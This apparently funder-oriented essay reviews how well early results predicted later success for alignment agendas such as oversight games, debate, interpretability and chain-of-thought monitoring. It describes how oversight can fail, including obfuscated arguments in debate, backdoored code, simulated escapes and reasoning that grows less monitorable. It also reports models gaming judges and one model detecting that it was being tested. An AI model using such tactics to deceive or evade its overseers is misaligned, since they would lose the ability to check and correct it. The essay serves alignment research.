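Players with equal ratings each win half the time, while an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Every model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines for how skill in each role rises with the general rating, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

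| Game | The overseer's task | As models get more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Overseers improve, the AI doesn't | 9.4% |

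Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 51.7% is almost no success at all.

The estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate ability. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so extra steps help only if they make each one much easier. Suppose that skill in a game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, and that players of equal general ability are evenly matched. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger then works 9% of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points, each works 24% of the time, and both work only 6% of the time.

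Now suppose the rules favour the overseer by 400 points. Oversight in one step then works half the time. With two steps, each works 76% of the time, and both work 58% of the time. So early experiments could be quite valuable to oversight researchers, because they could show whether a method gives the overseer an advantage over an equally capable model and whether that advantage grows as models improve.

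It is much less clear how far anyone can extend the lines. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues also expect a player's skill to stay flat until the player is capable enough to play, then rise, then level off once it plays about as well as possible. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game, but for the four oversight games they assumed that skill keeps rising in a straight line. If overseers level off before their opponents do, the estimates are too optimistic.

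Projections from today's models could also be too pessimistic. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, but the working flaws were no harder to spot, so attackers may stop improving once nearly every flaw works. Wargames could be too optimistic, because its models were only acting out an escape and tended to use similar strategies whatever their ability. A model that was really trying to escape might benefit much more from being smarter.

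Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025. Anyone could now repeat them with much stronger models to see whether the trends still hold. A funder should probably want at least one such test before relying on a trend, and it would cost far less than a scale-up.

### Proofs and counterexamples

Mathematics can describe a system of any ability, including one far beyond human level. A proof that a method works, or a counterexample in which it fails, shows what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether real systems satisfy them.

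Research on weak-to-strong generalization illustrates the difference well because its theorems support opposite conclusions. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a strong student improves on its weak supervisor by roughly as much as the two disagree. Intuitively, the student can easily learn only some rules, depending on how it already represents the world. If the correct rule is one of these and the supervisor's mistakes don't fit any of them, the student gets closer to the truth by failing to copy the mistakes. This result could be very useful in practice because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers.

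Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, start from different assumptions. They treat a model as a mixture of hidden concepts, and suppose that aligning it only requires changing how much weight each concept gets. The supervisor's labels are biased in a way the student can't identify. They prove that a student trained directly on such labels never fully reaches the right answer, even with unlimited data, and that the same is true if the strong model first tries to correct the labels. A third procedure does reach the right answer. It is too idealised to use on real language models, but it shows that the task is possible and that existing methods fall short.

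Both theorems can be correct, so the next question for a funder is whether a strong model would learn its supervisors' mistakes or ignore them. An experiment could test that directly. In a small example from Somerstep and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

Resolution's founders make a much stronger claim for theory, that it is a better way to decide which research directions are promising. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They have a point, because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, while an experiment tests one version of an idea on a few models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory should also be easier to automate, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. AI models have recently become good enough at mathematics for this to matter, and the founders cite the disproof of a famous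 Paul Erdős conjecture as evidence.

But they don't give evidence for the figure of a thousand, and a proof's value to a funder depends heavily on whether its assumptions fit later systems. Suppose that when the assumptions fit, researchers can find a proof for 95% of good agendas and 5% of bad ones. A proof then has a likelihood ratio of 19. When the assumptions don't fit, suppose they can find one for half of all agendas, good or bad. If the funder thinks there is an even chance that the assumptions fit, the ratio falls to about 2.6. If the chance is one in ten, the ratio is only 1.2.

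Resolution's founders accept much of this. They say their proofs will be about simplified settings, and that an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides. They want to establish guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about training, then move real training closer to those assumptions. They don't aim to prove that neural networks are safe. They also think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models are still much worse at this kind of judgement than the best researchers.

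The history of debate is a mild argument against putting theory first. By Irving's account, Barnes found the obstacle through an experiment, and researchers wrote down a mathematical version afterwards. That version let them see that the same problem might affect other oversight methods. Irving says that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that any of the oversight methods in use would work for a superintelligent model. A funder therefore can't confirm that any of these methods would work, but a theory pilot would have a clear target.

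### Forecasting what training will do

All these approaches depend on judging whether a result will carry over. In autumn 2026, two groups of researchers tried to predict this directly and measured how often they were right.

One reason to try is that training can have surprisingly broad effects. Irving described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and it began to express admiration for dictators. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether anyone could predict such effects from the training data alone. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. That gave them more than 5,000 questions about whether a particular dataset would make a particular misbehaviour noticeably worse in a particular model.

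Leading AI models were right on these questions about as often as a coin flip would be. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. So the researchers built a forecaster in which one AI model reads the data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines those ratings with how common the misbehaviour usually is and how prone the model being trained was to it beforehand.

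This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Given one case where the misbehaviour appeared and one where it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. To make the test resemble the real problem, the researchers developed the forecaster on the 12 weakest models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets it hadn't seen.

If the forecaster's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal, a warning has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Misbehaviour appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so a warning would raise the chance of misbehaviour to 39%, and an all-clear would lower it to 11%. That helps in choosing which data to inspect, but the forecasts are still far from certain.

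The study also covered a narrow range. The strongest models it tested included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, and it covered only training on examples, not training by trial and error. It measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but an audit of their behaviour in conversation showed little benefit.

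Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, instead examined how models represent values internally. They trained four models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' support for other values. They used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and had enough data to compare the effects of training on 49 of them.

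Before training, the researchers recorded how a model's internal activity differed between replies that supported a value and replies that opposed it. They expected that if two values had similar patterns, training on one would also strengthen the other. The similarity of the patterns had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effect, compared with only 0.05 for the similarity of written descriptions of the values. Methods of this type could not have scored above about 0.89, because they assume that any two values affect each other equally, which isn't quite true.

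A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so many effects would still be unexpected. More encouragingly for a funder, the patterns were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. If that holds for larger models, a map of values made cheaply on a small model could be some guide to a large one. Liu and colleagues call this initial evidence, and their largest model was only about four times the size of their smallest.

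Forecasts like these could give funders a record of successes and failures, which alignment research badly lacks. Researchers could publish predictions before each new generation of models and score them a few months later. If the predictions stayed accurate for several generations, funders would have good reason to trust those for the next. But scoring a prediction requires knowing whether the new model has misbehaved, so the record would stop growing around when people can no longer check what models do.

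## What did early results say about alignment agendas whose later course is known?

Nobody kept scored predictions for the alignment agendas of the past decade, but some of those agendas are old enough for us to compare what a funder could have concluded from their first results with what happened afterwards.

### Learning from human feedback

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach AI systems tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to define. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which one looked closer to the goal. One model learned to predict people's choices, and the robot learned to do what that model rated highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

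Another robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which only made it look to the human judge as if it had grasped the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that Christiano and Alec Radford also tried the method on language that summer, and that it didn't work. A funder who knew all this could have concluded that human feedback was an efficient way to teach simple physical tasks but probably not much use for language. A funder who cared mainly about language models could reasonably have stopped funding the work.

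It would also have been a mistake, because the method began to work on language within a few years, as the underlying models improved. DeepMind used it to train Sparrow, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and nearly all deployed language models have had some training of this kind. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on the broader practice of adjusting trained models by optimising their output.

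The backflip was a good sign of how useful the method would become, but the failure on language was misleading. Neither result shows whether human feedback can align a system whose work people can't judge. A year later, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) pointed out that the approach can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. The robot hand was a small example of this problem, which hasn't gone away. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies have tried very hard to stop models from getting high scores by cheating, and that the models they release still do it.

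### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way round this limit. The judge doesn't have to check everything, because each AI debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

The first results on debate were encouraging. In theory, debate lets a judge with limited time settle questions far too large to check directly, because the debaters can narrow an argument down to one disputed step. In a toy experiment, two agents argued about which handwritten digit was in an image by revealing a few of its pixels to a judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%. A funder could easily have seen these results as a case for scaling up.

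However, the theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, and the toy judge was a simple program. Barnes's physics debates at OpenAI used people in both roles instead. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that the team found a series of ways for a dishonest debater to win, and changed the rules to stop most of them:

- A debater could dodge questions and steer away from the weak parts of an argument. The team introduced a fixed format in which each side states its claims and the next round settles one of them.
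- A debater could make claims that were all true but misleading when taken together. The new rules let the opponent argue about which answer the claims supported.
- A debater could say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. For debates between AIs, the team proposed saving a copy of the debater at each statement, so that the opponent could question a copy that didn't know how the debate had gone since.

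The flaw they couldn't fix was the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can find. It works like this:

1. The dishonest debater has to defend a false answer. They choose a supporting claim that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is false.
2. They argue that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
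3. They support that claim in the same way, and repeat this until the argument is very large. It must contain a mistake somewhere, but they don't know where.
4. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake either. All they can say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
5. The judge checks a few steps and finds that they hold up. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

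Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example from cryptography, in which two debaters argue over whether a very large number has any prime factors. The honest debater uses a mathematical test that shows it does, without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but nobody can tell which without finding a factor, and that takes far more computing power than anyone has.

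A judge who distrusts any long argument whose author can't show that every step is right could also reject honest arguments, because these can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. For one physics question, the honest debater's argument had about 30 steps when it was less than half written out. The largest disagreement about any of the final steps was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%, so a judge would have needed to be extremely confident to choose correctly.

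As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they studied. Irving and others had raised a theoretical version of the problem years before. The experiment then showed that people could make such arguments often, in ordinary language, and in a way that was hard to distinguish from honest debate.

The debate pilot gave about as clear a signal as a pilot could. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but perhaps only those that are small compared with the computing power used to train the debaters. They doubted that arguments of that size could justify many important decisions. A funder could have concluded that a large debate programme should wait until someone had found a way round the problem. But Irving, who had hired Barnes, told 80,000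 Hours that he had fully understood the problem only a couple of years before the interview.

Some later experiments had much better results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help. The two results are compatible because the projects set different standards. Khan and colleagues tested whether debate was better than no help. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would reliably favour the right answer against a determined liar, and a 12% error rate is poor by that standard.

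Other researchers have tried to repair the theory. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the problem recurs. An AI can reach an answer by a short route when a version that a person could check may be too long for the AI to write out. Debaters therefore have to break the short version into parts, and they can do this in a way that leaves neither able to identify the wrong part. A more recent set of rules lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as the opponent, provided that small errors in the steps don't change the conclusion, but nobody knows how many important questions meet that condition.

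In 2026 Irving still said there was no good solution. The discouraging result from 2020 has not been overturned, but no one has tested it at the scale that matters because current models can't sustain a long debate.

### Sparse autoencoders and neurons

Interpretability researchers first hoped to understand a neural network by working out what each neuron responds to, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 by how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

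This looked like strong evidence against studying neurons directly, and much of the field switched to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of "features". It usually has far more features than the model has neurons, but only a few are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for a single concept, and some clearly seemed to. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When the researchers increased the feature's activity, the model mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote.

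A funder in mid-2024 would have seen that sparse autoencoders gave readable results and kept working on larger models, but there were some reasons for caution. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that several of the promising applications each studied a single example in detail and compared the method with alternatives of varying quality, and that surprisingly few researchers had published negative results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that his team at Google DeepMind learned little in the first half of 2024. They could measure and improve how well an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity in a readable form, but they didn't know whether this was helping with anything.

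The researchers learned more when they tested the method on a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported on trying to detect when a user is asking a model for something harmful. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They compared the method with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns directly from a model's activity on labelled examples.

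The researchers chose a task on which they thought sparse autoencoders might do well. If a few features captured the idea of harmful intent, a detector built from them should handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better than a probe that might have picked up irrelevant patterns. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, including new jailbreaks. The linear probe was nearly perfect. A detector using only one feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

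Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed direction because of this result alone, but other groups had reported similar failures on different tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. The DeepMind team lowered the method's priority and suggested that the field had somewhat over-invested in it. A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test with known true features and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

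Linear probes were already common, so a funder could probably have paid for a comparison like DeepMind's before the field scaled up. In that case, the early results were a poor guide mainly because researchers were measuring the wrong thing.

Sparse autoencoders did prove useful for some tasks. Smith and colleagues used them to find accidental formatting differences in their own data, which a detector could have relied on instead of the concept it was meant to detect. Nanda thinks they are quite good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but poor at detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind. Peng, Movva and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Position*. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them a valuable tool.

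The outcome also depends on how broadly a funder defines the agenda. Nanda describes a 2025 case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it had realised that they were tests. Researchers compared the model's activity on a prompt about being tested with that on a prompt about a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop believing that it was in a test, so they could evaluate it properly. A very simple interpretability technique had therefore proved useful, while the method that had attracted so much of the investment was disappointing people. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models down into understandable parts, and now does more work that it expects to help with safety within 18 months.

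In autumn 2026, the earlier negative findings about neurons began to look wrong. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, if their positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% more have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes the earlier results partly to weak tools and partly to the design of older models. In one early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data.

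Some of the original evidence was also thin. An influential early paper used a single circuit to show how networks mix up unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, never saw another like it and now believes the researchers misread it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it seem unrelated, but its output makes sense in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

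This evidence is still early. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as one job. Even if individual neurons are readable, the whole model might not be. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning only a few matter at any moment. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons for each word fragment as the smallest.

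Neurons have also done poorly on the kind of task that exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. The encouraging result for neurons is that they are readable, which was also the encouraging result for sparse autoencoders in 2024.

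### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers mostly reward the final answer and don't directly train the reasoning, so it can contain things a model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat. Another AI system could read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called a "unique opportunity for AI safety", though a fragile one.

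At first, the results supported the optimistic part. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning could catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. UK AISI wrote in May 2026 that existing ways of overseeing AI largely worked, but identified more than twenty ways they could get worse.

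*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems had begun to weaken, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. AI companies have noticed the same thing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

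Irving told 80,000 Hours that this might have been predictable, since people often reach an answer by intuition and explain it only afterward, and a model can do the same. A model that gets better at reaching answers directly has less need to write out its reasoning.

In this case the early signal was right, and so was the warning that came with it. A funder in 2025 could have concluded that the method was worth using immediately but was a poor basis for a long programme. The benefit began to shrink within 17 months, so a funder who paid for a two-year pilot before deciding whether to scale up would have seen the opportunity start to fade before the pilot ended.

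### A theory of how training shapes a model's character

One of Resolution's several theoretical agendas concerns what Irving calls personas. A language model learns from human writing that certain traits tend to go together, much as someone's opinion on one political issue lets you guess their opinion on others. Training that changes one trait can therefore change many.

Experiments have found that training a model on one kind of behaviour, bad or good, can change how it behaves elsewhere. One model trained to write insecure code began expressing admiration for dictators, and Anthropic saw something similar after training models in settings where they could cheat. OpenAI has found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread too. Irving wants a mathematical account of how these connected traits form and how they change as training continues, including after a model passes human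 level. A superintelligent system won't simply have a human personality, so the theory would have to describe what the original traits turn into.

Irving hopes that good behaviour is self-correcting within some range. If so, a model that starts close enough to good behaviour and helps train its successors might move closer to it over time, while a model that starts too far away might drift towards something terrible. Researchers could study this by training a small model along many branching paths and saving perhaps a thousand versions of it. They could then look for the points where training turns towards or away from good behaviour, and for tests that show when such a point is near.

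A funder can conclude from the experiments that there is a real effect to explain, but not that anyone can find a good theory of it or that the theory would hold for much more capable systems. Irving said that the experimental work was only a year or two old and that nobody had yet spent long on the theory, so there might be easy discoveries left to make. He also accepted that alignment may require hitting a very precise target, in which case there would be no such range and this approach would fail. Nobody knows yet whether the approach works, and nobody has said when to expect an answer. A theory that correctly predicted where an untried training run would tip would be the first strong signal.

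### The five agendas compared

| Agenda | First results | What a funder could have concluded | Position in late 2026 | Was the early signal right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People taught simulated robots cheaply, one robot fooled its judge, and a trial on language failed (2017) | Good for simple tasks, doubtful for language | Part of the training of nearly all deployed language models | Right about its usefulness, wrong about language, untested beyond human level |
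| Debate | Encouraging theory and a toy test (2018), then a flaw nobody could fix (2020) | Scale up in 2018, but solve the flaw first in 2020 | Partial repairs in theory, no good solution | Too optimistic in 2018, right so far in 2020 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Readable features, when neurons seemed unreadable (2023–24) | Give up on neurons and scale up autoencoders | Good for unexpected discoveries, poor at detecting known concepts, while neurons look readable again | Too optimistic about autoencoders, probably too pessimistic about neurons |
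| Written reasoning | It can reveal bad intentions, but perhaps not for long (2025) | Use it now and don't depend on it | Becoming less informative | Right, including the warning |
| Theory of personas | Training one trait changes others, for better or worse | There is something to explain | No established theory | Untested |

### Problems with judging by hindsight

These agendas are a biased sample because they are all well known. If human feedback had never got beyond simulated robots, few people would now discuss the backflip. Failures are much easier to miss. The unsuccessful 2017 trial on language, for example, came up only in passing, in an interview nine years later. Even Arb Research, which looks for early work that is hard to describe and for ideas that didn't work out, says it mostly captures research that people can already write papers about.

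A funder needs to know how often agendas that eventually fail have encouraging early results. Suppose 100 agendas get a pilot and ten would eventually work. Nine of those ten have encouraging early results, but so do 60 of the other 90. A historian who studied only the ten successes would find that 90% had encouraging early results. A funder who backed every agenda with encouraging results would succeed with nine out of 69, or 13%, which is barely better than the 10% expected from choosing at random.

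Hindsight also makes some signals look clearer than they were. The robot hand now looks like an early warning about models that fool their judges, but in 2017 it looked like a camera problem, and the researchers' fix seemed adequate. Barnes's team likewise found one flaw after another, and the last one stood out only after they had failed to fix it. A funder who read their notes halfway through would have seen a team that was solving its problems.

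Some of the verdicts in this table will probably need correcting. In early 2024, most people drawing up a similar table would have listed neurons as a failure and sparse autoencoders as a success, and both entries would have needed correcting by the end of 2026.

The success of human feedback is also little evidence that it could align a superhuman system. Companies adopted it because it makes models more helpful and pleasant to use, which it would do even if it couldn't align such a system. Arb Research lists some of the assumptions behind this kind of training, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. User satisfaction doesn't show that either assumption is true. So none of the five agendas has a final result on what matters most to an alignment funder, which is whether it would help align a superhuman system.

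Five cases are too few to give a success rate. If early results were no better than a coin flip, there would still be about a 19% chance that they were right in at least four of the five. The cases also aren't independent, since Christiano, Irving and Amodei were each involved in more than one. A success rate would also depend on how we count an agenda like debate, where the first signal was too optimistic and the next one wasn't.

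### Did bad news last longer than good news?

On the whole, early results indicated how these agendas would turn out, with two large exceptions. Promising findings usually held up in a weaker form. Human feedback works where people can judge the results, debate helps with modest questions, sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring, and models' written reasoning is still worth reading. Early results had suggested something more ambitious for all but the last.

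Some early negative results still hold. Models still exploit judges who can't see everything, nine years after a robot hand fooled human evaluators by only appearing to grasp an object. The problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved after six years of attempts. The finding that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler tools at detecting known concepts has held for almost two years. Models' written reasoning is already becoming less informative, as earlier work warned it might.

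Two early negative results did not last, the failure of human feedback on language and the apparent unreadability of neurons. Both findings accurately described what researchers saw, but they were due to the models and tools of the time. Anyone who gave up on either idea would have missed a great deal. The bad news that lasted usually came with a reason that better models wouldn't remove. For example, in debate, a judge who can check only part of an argument can miss a mistake however clever the debaters are, and a more capable liar can build a longer argument.

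In 2023 many researchers thought neurons were unreadable for a deep reason, that a network with more concepts than neurons has to pack unrelated concepts together. This explanation was plausible and had some mathematics behind it, but if Cammarata is right, it was mostly wrong. Researchers could have checked by repeating the ratings every year or two on newer models with better tools. That would have taken far fewer resources than the research programme that the original ratings helped to justify.

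## Can researchers or AI systems tell early which alignment work is promising?

The researchers who gave up on neurons in 2023 had accurate data but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A pilot helps a funder only if somebody can tell what its result means for the agenda. Funders mostly rely on experts for this, or increasingly on AI models. Several groups have measured how good these judgments are, usually by asking people or models to compare proposals before anyone has done the work.

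### How often alignment researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They first had to find out how well people agree about those proposals.

They started with 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for a fellowship programme. Each described a roughly pilot-sized project, with four months of work for one or two people and a computing budget of up to $15,000 a month. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some more. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

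Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the results. Four of them read each set of three proposals, gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion.

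| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

People choosing at random would agree half the time, so only the strongly confident judgments after discussion, 65 of the 353 comparisons, were clearly better than chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it seems to have helped the people who felt sure afterward.

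Low agreement limits how accurate the judges can be, because when two people disagree about which proposal is better, one of them must be wrong. At 53% agreement, they couldn't be right more than about 77% of the time on average, even if they were right whenever they agreed. A more realistic estimate assumes that their mistakes are independent. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability

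p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 53% then means that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and a rate of 68% means 80%. If the researchers share mistaken beliefs, their true accuracy is lower.

Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, someone had misread the proposal or both researchers found it confusing, and in another 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix those problems. But another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Ten more minutes of discussion won't settle those disagreements, and a pilot might not settle the ones about future systems.

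### Easy comparisons and hard ones

For the test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

The filtering makes sense for testing AI models, since there is little point in marking a model wrong when experts dispute the answer. But it removed the hard cases, which take up most of a selective funder's time. The hard choices for UK AISI's Alignment Project, as for the NIH's panels, were between proposals that were all fairly good, not between a 5 and a 2.

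The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Some of the gap between the models and the experts may be easy to close. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it usually disagreed with the experts on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although Baig and colleagues had told the human judges not to focus on that.

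Being good at other work doesn't seem to be enough to tell which alignment work is promising. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten points, so these results don't support a precise ranking of models.

A model with a perfect score on TASTE would only have reproduced experts' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether the experts' favourites would have succeeded. In early 2024, experts would presumably have favoured sparse autoencoders over neurons, and with strong confidence.

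### Predicting results that people can check

Testing whether experts are right, rather than whether they agree, requires ideas with known results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers. A pair might be two ways of getting round a model's safety training. The task was to predict which idea did better on most of the conference paper's benchmarks.

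Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave each of 45 pairs to a group of five who knew the topic. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45, slightly worse than guessing. Even the best performer on each topic, identified after the results were known, was right only 60% of the time. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but random guessing would produce 69% agreement, so this is weak evidence that they shared an understanding of the field.

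Ordinary AI models also did no better than chance. But after training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs the experts judged.

A funder would probably see accuracy below 77% in practice. The pairs came from published papers, so ideas that never worked well enough to publish are mostly missing. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas, accuracy fell to 63.6%.

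Still, the improvement suggests that models can learn this kind of judgment from a record of what worked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past results could match or beat much larger ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 experiment records from nine research settings. Giving models results from one setting noticeably improved their rankings of untried changes in that setting, and some of the benefit carried over to others. Providing these results could help more than switching to another model or giving the model longer to think.

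Alignment funders might gain more from publishing the results of their pilots, including the failures, than from finding cleverer reviewers. But a model trained on those results would mostly learn to predict short-run experimental outcomes. Training it to predict long-run value would require many pairs of alignment agendas for which we know which one helped align a near-transformative system, and no such data exists.

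Predictions seem to get worse as the outcome gets further from the experiment. *TastyBench* asked models which of two projects would collect citations faster, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. Citations are a poor measure of a project's worth anyway. The paper concluded that these models didn't have superhuman research taste, but it did not conclude that they were worse than people.

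### Models that approve nearly everything

A funder might settle for an easier task, such as using a model to reject proposals whose experiments couldn't answer their research question. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench* with 1,099 proposals. They reconstructed the proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, leaving out the results. Reviewers had already rated each paper's soundness.

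On average, 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones, so an approval had a likelihood ratio of only 1.24. In this collection, where 58% of proposals were sound, an approval would raise the chance that a proposal was sound to about 63%.

When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, the approval rate fell to 20% for unsound proposals and 36% for sound ones. This raised the likelihood ratio to about 1.8, but the models rejected nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4, the best judge under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

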